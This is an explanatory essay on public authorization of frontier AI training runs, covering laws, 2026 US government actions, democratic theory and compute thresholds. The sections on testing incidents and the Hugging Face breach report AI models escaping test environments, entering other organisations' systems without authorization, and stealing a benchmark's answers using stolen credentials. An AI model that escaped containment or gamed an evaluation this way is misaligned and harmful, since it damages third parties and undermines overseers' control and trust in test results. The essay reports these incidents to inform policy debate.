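# Public approval of individual frontier AI training runs

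## What a frontier training run is and who decides on it today

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models of its day. It occupies tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A few companies carry out these runs, most of them in the United States and the rest mainly in China. Under public approval, each run would need permission from voters or from a body answerable to the public, such as a licensing board, a citizens' assembly or a parliament. Governments make such decisions about nuclear reactors, dams and drug trials, but the company developing an AI model decides on its own whether to train it.

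### How a frontier model is made

A model is a neural network, which is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed recipe for using them to turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding. Before training, the weights are random and the output is noise.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes trillions of words of text and code in small pieces. At each step it predicts what comes next, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Nobody programs the resulting abilities by hand. Engineers can use smaller experiments to forecast the finished model's average prediction error fairly well, but they are much worse at forecasting what the model will be able to do.

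During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights at a given moment. The usual reason is that hardware failures can interrupt the run. Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips in 2024. A checkpoint is also a working model, so anyone with access to it can test it while training continues.

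In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, programming jobs or long assignments on a computer. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This turns a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that acts on its own for hours. A developer can return to this stage months later, so where a run ends is partly a matter of definition. California's law adds the computing power used in the original run to that used in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning or other material change, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

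Before the public sees the model, the developer's staff test it and often use it for work such as writing code or running AI experiments. The model can already cause harm at this stage. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorization, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. The developer then releases the model, usually in steps. Most American developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can withdraw, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot take them back.

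Someone could say no at five points in this sequence.

| Point | What exists at that moment | What a refusal stops |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run starts | A plan, a budget, reserved chips, results from small experiments | The whole computation |
| At a checkpoint | A partly trained model that outsiders could test | The remaining training |
| Before reinforcement learning | A strong predictor of text with little skill as an agent | Training in how to act |
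| Before internal use | A trained model in the developer's hands | Its use in the developer's own work |
| Before release | A tested model with safeguards | Access for customers and the public |

### The example run

The example run is a hypothetical training run that uses 100,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 2.5×10^15 arithmetic operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so we assume the run averages 40% of that peak.

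- Speed: 100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.40 = 10^20 operations a second
- Duration: 100 days × 86,400 seconds = 8.64×10^6 seconds
- Training compute: 10^20 × 8.64×10^6 ≈ 8.6×10^26 operations
- Cost: 100,000 chips × 2,400 hours × $3 per chip-hour = $720 million

Training compute, the total number of operations, is the usual measure of a run's size. Its unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation.

The hardware assumptions are fairly realistic. A speed of 2.5×10^15 operations per second matches the 16-bit rating of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1. A developer can roughly double the speed by training in 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally do not publish the total compute used to train their leading models, so outsiders estimate it. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10^26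 operations to train. Frontier compute had been growing several-fold a year up to then, so the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger than the example.

The assumed price of $3 per chip-hour is less certain. It is within the range that cloud companies charged in 2025 to rent chips of this class or the one before it. At $2 the example run costs $480 million, and at $5 it costs $1.2 billion. These figures exclude salaries, data and preliminary experiments, which together can cost more than the run.

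### What the law asks of a developer

The developer's chief executive and senior staff decide to start a run, within a budget that the board and investors will accept. They don't need consent from outsiders. Most developers have adopted their own safety frameworks, which list dangerous levels of capability and the precautions to take at each. The developer also judges whether its model has reached one of these levels. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports the company's own finding that its new model stayed below the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its framework.

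The people who make these judgements also face commercial pressure to proceed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The article also reports that Anthropic, in a leaked share prospectus, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology.

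No jurisdiction with rules for frontier models appears to require approval before training, although bills now before the US Congress would let a federal regulator block some models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and proposals, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice. Four duties recur throughout: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks and reducing them. None of the four requires a developer to get permission. China comes closer because its regulators assess many generative AI services before the public can use them, but those rules don't cover research and development that a company keeps to itself.

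In the European Union, the AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, which the example run would pass after about 28 hours. A developer that plans to offer the model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve their chips well ahead, so the notice can be due before the run begins. The Commission cannot respond by refusing permission. The developer must then evaluate the model, mitigate serious risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine the developer or restrict the model's availability on the European market. CSIS judged that this regime covers more models and a wider set of harms than any American state law.

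Three American states have similar frontier AI laws with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the example run reaches on its twelfth day. California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The legislature's stated intent was "to create more transparency" (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

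Illinois went furthest, with a law its governor signed in July 2026 that requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In most other respects, the law closely tracks theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, the audits start in January 2028, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins); the larger fine is about the cost of ten hours of computing on the example run.

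One American bill, California's SB 1047, would have set conditions on starting a training run. Before training began, developers would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down completely. A developer that met these conditions could then have started the run without anyone else's approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included the shutdown requirement.

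President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies that were developing certain powerful models, or showed an intent to develop them, to report on their training and security to the Commerce Department. President Trump repealed the order in 2025. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, an Institute for Law & AI memo written while Biden's order was in force, concluded that a president could not create a complete licensing regime for training without a new statute. A partial regime might rest on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president steer industry for national defence. Under it, the government might allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its conditions, but the memo considered such a step unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely.

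### The clearance of GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026 the federal government nonetheless decided when the public could use certain models. The trigger was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic had released it only to a restricted group in April. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models before deployment. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) drew attention to a clause in section 3(c) under which nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models.

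Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, barring access by people who were not US citizens. Under American export law, showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The models disappeared from public access altogether, probably because an open online service cannot easily sort its users by citizenship.

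OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. The company had been previewing it to officials for about a month and expected, at worst, a staggered launch. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model to only around 20 companies. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participants' names with the government, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that the administration had also approved a limited release of Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration consented to a general release on 8 July, and it took place the next day. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), OpenAI's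 chief executive, Sam Altman, said the release came after "many changes" and a "collaborative back and forth".

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. Conner's organisation is a critic of the administration, and the claim that the export controls contradicted the June order goes a little too far, since section 3(c) limits only what that section authorizes and the controls rested on other law. But the main argument is sound, because a company that has watched a rival lose access to its customers will treat a request as an order. Conner also objects to the administration's decision not to publish the framework it finished in early August. Outsiders therefore cannot check what standard a model must meet or whether officials apply the same standard to every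 company.

The episode changed little about the decision to train. The officials examined a model that already existed and asked about its skill in cyberattacks. By then OpenAI had spent the computing budget, and it could keep using the model internally while it waited. No member of the public had any part in the decision.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does cover training. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use for AI.) The accord sets out four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend, during both training and deployment. An internal team checks that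 the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they report.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The text says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

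A few days later, on 4 October, Trump announced a task force to follow this up (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force would commission a study of AI risk and build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other incidents. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting.

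On 3 December the Force and the six companies set deadlines for the accord. Each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on the board committee is weaker, as the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will report to a committee of the company's own board, so an auditor who thought a run too dangerous to continue would have to persuade the company to stop it.

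## What it means for the public to authorize something

An authorization is a decision that a training run legally needs in order to start or continue. Several weaker arrangements can look similar from outside. Under notification, the developer only has to tell a public body what it plans, as the EU's AI Act requires. Under consultation, the developer or the government must ask people for their views but may then go against them. A veto is a power to stop a run that may otherwise go ahead.

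The differences show when a public body objects to the example run, or never answers.

| Arrangement | The body objects | The body says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The run starts | The run starts |
| Consultation | The run starts, perhaps after a written reply | The run starts |
| Veto | The run stops | The run starts |
| Authorization | The run does not start | The default rule settles it |

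A body can also attach conditions to its approval. It might approve the example run provided that training compute stays below 10^27 operations and outside testers examine a checkpoint every 20 days. Conditional approval gives the body more influence than a plain yes or no, but only if it can detect a breach and halt the run.

### The default rule

A default rule determines what happens when the deadline passes without a decision. In American drug trials, the default is to proceed. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the application takes effect 30 days after the agency receives it unless the agency orders a "clinical hold", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011). FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2025) shows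 the same wording still in force. The company does not need written approval, so the FDA's power at this stage is closer to a 30-day veto.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company's blueprint for a federal law, has a similar default for model releases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, by a statutory deadline. If it missed the deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty. Under such a rule, Congress could reduce the number of checks by cutting the office's budget, without changing the law. The loss would be smaller than it sounds under OpenAI's plan, because CAISI could only recommend changes, not block a release, even when it finished on time.

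The default alone can determine whether a run starts. Suppose a seven-member board considers the example run with one member absent, and the others split three to three. The run starts if the rule lets it proceed unless a majority of the board objects, but not if the rule requires a majority to approve it.

If a training run may proceed when the board has not decided, the developer benefits from anything that slows the board down, such as an application of 10,000 pages. Requiring the run to wait lets anyone who can delay the board block it. A president could stop every run by leaving board seats empty, and would never have to defend a refusal. The FDA lets trials proceed by default, which is tolerable partly because it can also suspend a trial that has begun. Letting AI runs proceed by default would also be less dangerous if the board could stop them at a checkpoint.

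### Three routes to a public decision

A decision can be binding without being democratic. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2025) uses a definition from political philosophy, in which a democratic process has "a kind of equality among the participants at an essential stage". In a direct vote, that stage is the final count. When elected politicians decide, or appoint someone to decide, it is the election. With selection by lot, every resident has the same chance of a seat, and the people chosen have equal votes.

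Each way of getting public authorization has a different weakness. In a referendum, someone casting one vote among millions has little reason to study a training run. An election combines AI with taxes, wars and other issues, so the result is little evidence of what voters think about any particular run. Members of a citizens' assembly, who are chosen by lot, can study the case for weeks, but other residents can't choose or remove them.

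Defenders of democracy also disagree about why it confers legitimacy, meaning the right to have a decision accepted. Some emphasize participation, because people should share in power over their own lives and nobody should be at the mercy of someone else's will. Others emphasize results, because many people together know things that a few do not and may therefore choose better. Ovadya and colleagues cite both, but the two reasons can conflict. If a citizens' assembly approved a run and the model later helped an attacker shut down a power grid, the decision would be the public's own mistake on the first view, but would count against assemblies on the second. A board of specialists that erred less often would produce better results but deny the public a share in the decision. An argument from results therefore needs evidence that public bodies decide well, and an argument from participation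 needs the participants to hold real power.

### Arnstein's ladder and the Democracy Levels

Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the classic attempt to measure that power. She had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a programme for rebuilding poor neighbourhoods, and ranked what she saw there and in similar schemes on eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to "educate" or "cure" the participants. On the next three, informing, consultation and placation, residents can speak and may sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give residents a share of the decision.

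One of her cases shows how a vote can rank near the bottom. In New Haven, officials called 300 residents to a meeting about a plan that residents had not helped write. When the crowd grew angry, the director asked for a show of hands on each part, starting with whether people favoured a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who favours motherhood. A national vote on whether to develop AI to cure disease would be just as empty, however many people took part.

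Philadelphia's residents did better after they threatened to protest against the city's grant application. Their organisation won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. The money mattered as much as the seats, because residents in most other cities depended on officials for technical advice, and it was poor. A public body ruling on a training run would be in the same position if all its experts worked for the developer.

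Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and said the real world might need 150 rungs. The ladder fits a training run imperfectly, because the residents she wrote about shared a neighbourhood and could organise, while the people exposed to a frontier model may have nothing else in common. The top rung is also not always the right one. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose varying participation with risk, from public comment on low-risk systems to veto rights over high-risk ones.

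Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels are a newer scale for AI, modelled on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. They track how much of a decision has moved from a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, to a democratic process. Their own example is a set of rules on AI persuasion. Applied to training, the levels would look like this:

| Level | Role of the democratic process | The example run |
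|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The developer's executives decide |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel advises them |
| 2 | Makes a decision that stands unless the authority overrides it by a preset procedure | The panel's refusal stands unless the executives can show a listed reason to override it |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's refusal is final, but the developer chose to ask |
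| 4 | Makes binding decisions whenever a preset condition is met | Every run above 10^26 operations goes to the panel |
| 5 | Also controls when and how such processes happen | Public bodies can change the threshold and the panel's rules |

Public authorization of individual runs begins at level 4, because at level 3 a developer could ask the public only about the runs it expected them to approve and start the others without asking.

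The level measures how much power a process has, not whether it should have that power. Ovadya and colleagues grade the quality of the process separately because, they warn, a binding process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants can lock in a bad decision. They use Meta's Oversight Board to illustrate the difference. The board is at level 4 because its rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company, but Meta did not design it to represent the public.

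### Do people exposed to a serious risk deserve a say?

The case for public authorization has three premises: people deserve a say in serious risks that others impose on them, frontier training runs impose such risks, and general laws alone cannot provide that say. The conclusion is that people must have a say in each run.

The first of these has wide appeal. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces it to the intuition that "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life". Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for a democratic process is stronger when a decision harms or benefits third parties who cannot reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the process.

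However, people often impose risks on each other without asking. Drivers do not ask pedestrians for permission, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a right to refuse. Societies manage the risk with speed limits, insurance and lawsuits. The reply is that having a say means sharing in a collective decision, not holding a veto. The tools that work for driving also depend on accidents being frequent enough to learn from and small enough to compensate. The damage from a disaster caused by an AI model could exceed everything its developer owns, and money cannot compensate people who are killed.

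Deciding who should take part is harder. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. Applying this principle simply is circular, because who is affected depends on the outcome, which depends on who votes. If American voters reject the example run, people in Kenya never face its risks and so seem to have had no claim to vote, but if American voters approve it, Kenyans do face the risks and should have had a vote.

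Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, escapes the circle by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible outcome of any possible agenda. That would include nearly everyone on Earth in nearly every decision, and Goodin accepts a single worldwide electorate. On this view, including too many people does little harm, since those with nothing at stake would vote at random and cancel each other out. Future generations cannot vote, so guardians would have to speak for them, much as parents do for young children. Goodin grants that a global democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps even undesirable while people care so little about distant strangers.

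*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that only this broad reading is coherent, but objects that a principle covering everybody can no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. It adds that if people's interests entitle them to a vote, those with more at stake might deserve more votes.

A worldwide electorate seems less absurd for a frontier model than for most laws, because people can use or misuse the model almost anywhere. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, and a vote among them would be lopsided because the United States would collect much of the tax revenue and military advantage from a run while other countries shared the dangers. Fung and Gray, introducing a collection of essays on the principle, observe that democracies organised by territory give affected outsiders no democratic way to protect their interests. If American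 voters refused a run, those outsiders would be spared the dangers but might also lose new medicines. The principle therefore gives people abroad a claim to a say but provides no institution that could honour it. Until one exists, a national vote would include far more of the affected people than a meeting of the developer's executives does.

### Do frontier runs impose such a risk?

The developers themselves say their technology could do enormous harm. OpenAI's blueprint lists cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of human control among the severe, and in some cases potentially catastrophic, risks that federal law should address. OpenAI also sees early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but requesting regulation or warning investors, as Anthropic's leaked prospectus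 does, could cost them money, which makes it less likely that these statements are just advertising.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that training itself imposes the risk. The run is a calculation in a data centre. Harm comes later, when someone releases the model, steals it or misuses it, and the law can deal with each of those acts. Most frontier runs so far have produced a useful product and no disaster.

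The testing incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed weaken this objection, because the models caused trouble before any decision to release them. A good safety record is also poor evidence about rare disasters. Nobody has measured the probability, but if a run had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an accident that killed a million people, its expected toll would be 100 deaths. We would not let a dam's owner decide alone whether such a risk was acceptable. Still, the premise holds much better for some runs than for others. A run that reproduces last year's model on cheaper chips adds little danger, even if it passes the same compute threshold as one that produces new abilities.

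### Must the say cover each run?

Democracies rarely put single cases to the public. Legislators write a general law, officials apply it, and voters who dislike the results elect different legislators. Nobody holds a referendum on whether to approve a heart drug, for example. This saves time, and it also limits favoritism, because legislators have less room to reward friends and punish enemies when they write one rule that applies to every company than when they vote on a named company's project.

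Officials with delegated authority can still make case-by-case decisions. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, distinguish general permits, which let anyone in a defined category go ahead, from specific permits, which an agency tailors to one applicant after studying the facts. *Designing Federal Permitting Programs* (2015), a recommendation from ACUS, the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, also describes hybrids of the two. A general permit for training might let any developer with approved security and a tested shutdown procedure start a run.

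General rules work best when legislators can describe the danger in advance. They can do this for a bridge, whose load engineers can calculate, but not for a model whose abilities are still hard to forecast. A law covering such models will probably rely on a phrase like "unacceptable risk", which leaves the important decision to whoever applies it.

That is a strong argument for specific permits but a weaker one for having the public grant them, since an expert regulator could also judge each run. The case for public approval depends on how much of the judgement concerns values. Ovadya and colleagues agree that non-experts should not make technical decisions, but they point out that many choices about AI concern goals. Specialists can estimate how much a model would help an amateur to make a pathogen, but their training does not qualify them to decide how much of that danger is worth accepting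 for faster drug research. Even so, the public could answer such a question once for many runs, through a standing mandate that a regulator applied. The premise is therefore the weakest of the three as a claim about every run, and most convincing when a run raises a question that existing rules do not answer.

OpenAI also disagrees with supporters of public authorization on this point. Its blueprint says that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab" and belong to democratic processes, but it leaves each deployment decision with the developer. These positions are compatible only if general law provides enough democratic control.

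### Hard cases

Suppose Congress banned runs above 10^26 operations without a licence from a commissioner whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The commissioner's approval would be a public authorization by delegation, because voters chose the people who wrote the law and filled the post. The Democracy Levels still class a commissioner who decides alone as a unilateral authority at level 0, or level 1 if a citizens' panel advises. These results are compatible because the delegation test traces where the power came from, while the levels measure how much of this particular decision the public holds. The link to voters would be stronger if Congress set a definite standard and required the commissioner to publish reasons, and very weak if the statute said only "in the public interest" and the commissioner's term outlasted the president's.

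A president's informal request fails the test for a different reason. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch. On Goodin's account, a binding law applies to you and you must obey it, usually because there is a penalty as well as a moral reason. The export controls on Anthropic met the legal part of that description, and the company complied although it disputed them. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, however unwise that might have been, because winning an election gives a president the power to carry out the law but does not make the president's requests law. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports critics' further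 complaint that a company has no appeal when such a decision goes against it.

A customer poll is even further from an authorization. If a developer asked 50 million subscribers whether to train its next model and 80% said yes, the developer could ignore the answer, and people without a subscription would share the risk without a vote. An opinion poll of the whole population would include those people, but it still wouldn't bind anyone. Arnstein also criticized surveys in which poor mothers repeatedly said they most wanted small playgrounds, because most of the mothers did not know what else they could ask for. She thought they might have answered differently had they known that free health insurance was possible.

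Panels convened by AI companies are more serious. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to shape its models' behaviour. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) read the teams' reports and questioned about half of the teams. They found that the company's call had already settled much of what participation would mean. Participation had to work at large scale, concern a single general-purpose model and produce abstract principles on which people agreed. A participant who thought that OpenAI should not train its next model would have had no way to express that view. Moats and Ganguly accept that this was a pilot by a company with a profit motive, and conclude that participation in AI should not happen through AI companies alone.

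Ovadya and colleagues place both Anthropic's public exercise on principles for its models and Meta's Community Forums at only level 1 in their assessment. They still defend company schemes, arguing that developers know more than governments, can move faster and operate across borders, and that governments could later adopt the methods that work. This is a persuasive reason to experiment, but it does not show that a company will obey a panel that refuses a run worth billions.

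Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes that point in response to a September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators desks and employee-like access at Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to have supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revise its proposals whenever they become inconvenient. Karpf also argues that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR, the testing organisation Amodei named, has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

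Karpf argues mostly by analogy, for example to Arthur Andersen's failure as Enron's auditor. Karpf also reports that Amodei wants the government to make testing and auditing compulsory, so the charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is overstated. But the objection that a company can revoke its promises applies to any panel the company creates, however representative. Such a panel could authorize a run only if a law, or a contract that outsiders could enforce, prevented the company from overruling or dissolving it.

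## Why ask before training, and which runs to ask about

A public body could rule on a frontier model before its developer trains it, or wait until the model is ready for release. Governments have so far waited. The Trump administration cleared GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had built it, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can now evaluate models before their release. The argument for asking earlier is that things can go wrong between the start of training and release.

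### Before training or before release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the models' skill at cyberattacks, and OpenAI had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work. According to OpenAI (2026), the test environment had no direct internet access and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, got into its servers using stolen credentials and more unknown flaws, and took the answers from its database. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the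 attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other was more capable, and OpenAI later described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release, so a check before release would not have applied to it.

However, a rule about testing might have been enough. A regulator could have required a test network with no route to the internet and let OpenAI decide whether to train the model.

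Theft is harder to prevent with rules of that kind. Once the weights exist, a thief can copy them whether or not the developer has permission to sell access. The developer can also use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A later refusal also costs the developer more. Before the example run starts, the developer can put its reserved chips to other work, but by release it has spent $720 million and its investors will press hard for approval.

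The main advantage of waiting until after training is that testers can examine the finished model. Suppose one run in 20 would produce a model too dangerous to release, and nobody can tell beforehand which one. A board that ruled only before training would have to refuse all 20 to be sure of stopping it. If the board waited, and its tests caught four in five of the dangerous models, it would miss a dangerous model in one of every 100 runs and could approve nearly all the rest. The size of a planned run is a poor substitute for these tests. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

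A board that rules before training therefore has to base its decision mostly on the size of the run, the security of the weights, the isolation of the test network and the results that would halt training, rather than on the model's abilities. It can judge those abilities at the checkpoints, if it keeps the power to stop the run there. This seems better than requiring approval only at release, which would not cover the prototype in OpenAI's test network, or only at the start, when people would have to judge a model that nobody has seen.

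### What counts as one run

A law also has to specify when a developer needs new permission. Developers routinely start from the weights of an earlier model, so treating each uninterrupted computation as a run won't work. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced, instead apply the EU threshold to the cumulative compute behind a model.

A workable definition would count every operation that adjusted the weights of a model or of any earlier version it was built from. The developer would need permission before the total passed the threshold, and again before it rose more than a third above the last approved total. If a board approved the example run at 8.6×10^26 operations, the developer would have to return before passing 1.15×10^27. The one-third figure comes from the same guidelines, where it determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the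 legal duties of a provider.

**Further training.** In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model made by further training its earlier model V3. DeepSeek put the cost of that step at about $294,000, against $5.6 million for V3, so R1 would have fallen far below the one-third mark despite being much better than V3 at mathematics. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts V3 and R1 as a single model for the same reason, but acknowledges that some later variants could be significant in their own right. Requiring permission for all further training would be worse, because businesses fine-tune models all the time to adapt them to their own work, typically using less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It would be better to add a rule that developers must return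 when a model's test scores rise sharply.

The cumulative definition covers runs in which reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining. If a developer uses 6×10^25 operations for each, neither stage passes 10^26 but the total does. The developer would have to apply for approval before starting reinforcement learning, when the board could already test the pretrained model.

**A small model taught by a larger one.** In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher". Suppose the example run's model is the teacher and uses 200 billion weights to produce each token (a word or part of one), at about two operations per weight. Generating a trillion tokens of answers then takes 4×10^23 operations. Training a student with 20 billion weights on those answers takes another 1.2×10^23, at about six operations per weight per token. The AI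 Act's recitals count the computing used to generate synthetic data, but the total here is still only a twentieth of the EU threshold. If the law also counted the teacher's training, almost any student of a frontier model would need permission, including a harmless one that sorts a hospital's letters. The board could instead set conditions on distillation when it approves the teacher. These would bind the developer, but not an outsider who bought access to the teacher and trained a student on its answers.

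**Many linked runs.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that a company with computing power equal to a million Nvidia H100 chips could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, and that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million in 2025. Ten models with separate weights count as ten runs. If the developer then combines parts of them into a larger model, their compute is added together, and the developer needs permission to combine them.

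Experiments are harder to count because they leave behind knowledge but no weights. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* concludes that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. Under a law that counted only the final run, compute would have appeared to fall. But if every experiment counted towards every later model, the total would become a measure of the company's size, and there are simpler ways to measure that.

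**Continuous improvement by AI agents.** OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If such agents eventually retrain a model every day, the work will have no natural beginning or end. Under the one-third rule, a developer that kept all the chips of the example run working on the same model would still need a new approval after 33 days, then after another 44, then after another 59. A board might manage that schedule, but public votes could not be held so often. For continuous training it would make more sense to approve an allowance, such as 5×10^26 further operations over six months, much as fisheries regulators set a catch limit instead of ruling on each trip.

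### Why laws use compute, and how the thresholds erode

Legislators chose compute because a developer knows it before training starts and can document it from chip records, and because models trained with more of it are on average more capable. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, describe it as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. The AI Act uses it this way. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", and training above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that it does. As the law firm Freshfields explains, the developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can classify smaller models itself or revise the number. The three American state laws use a higher figure, 10^26, as did the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025 that the Trump administration dropped.

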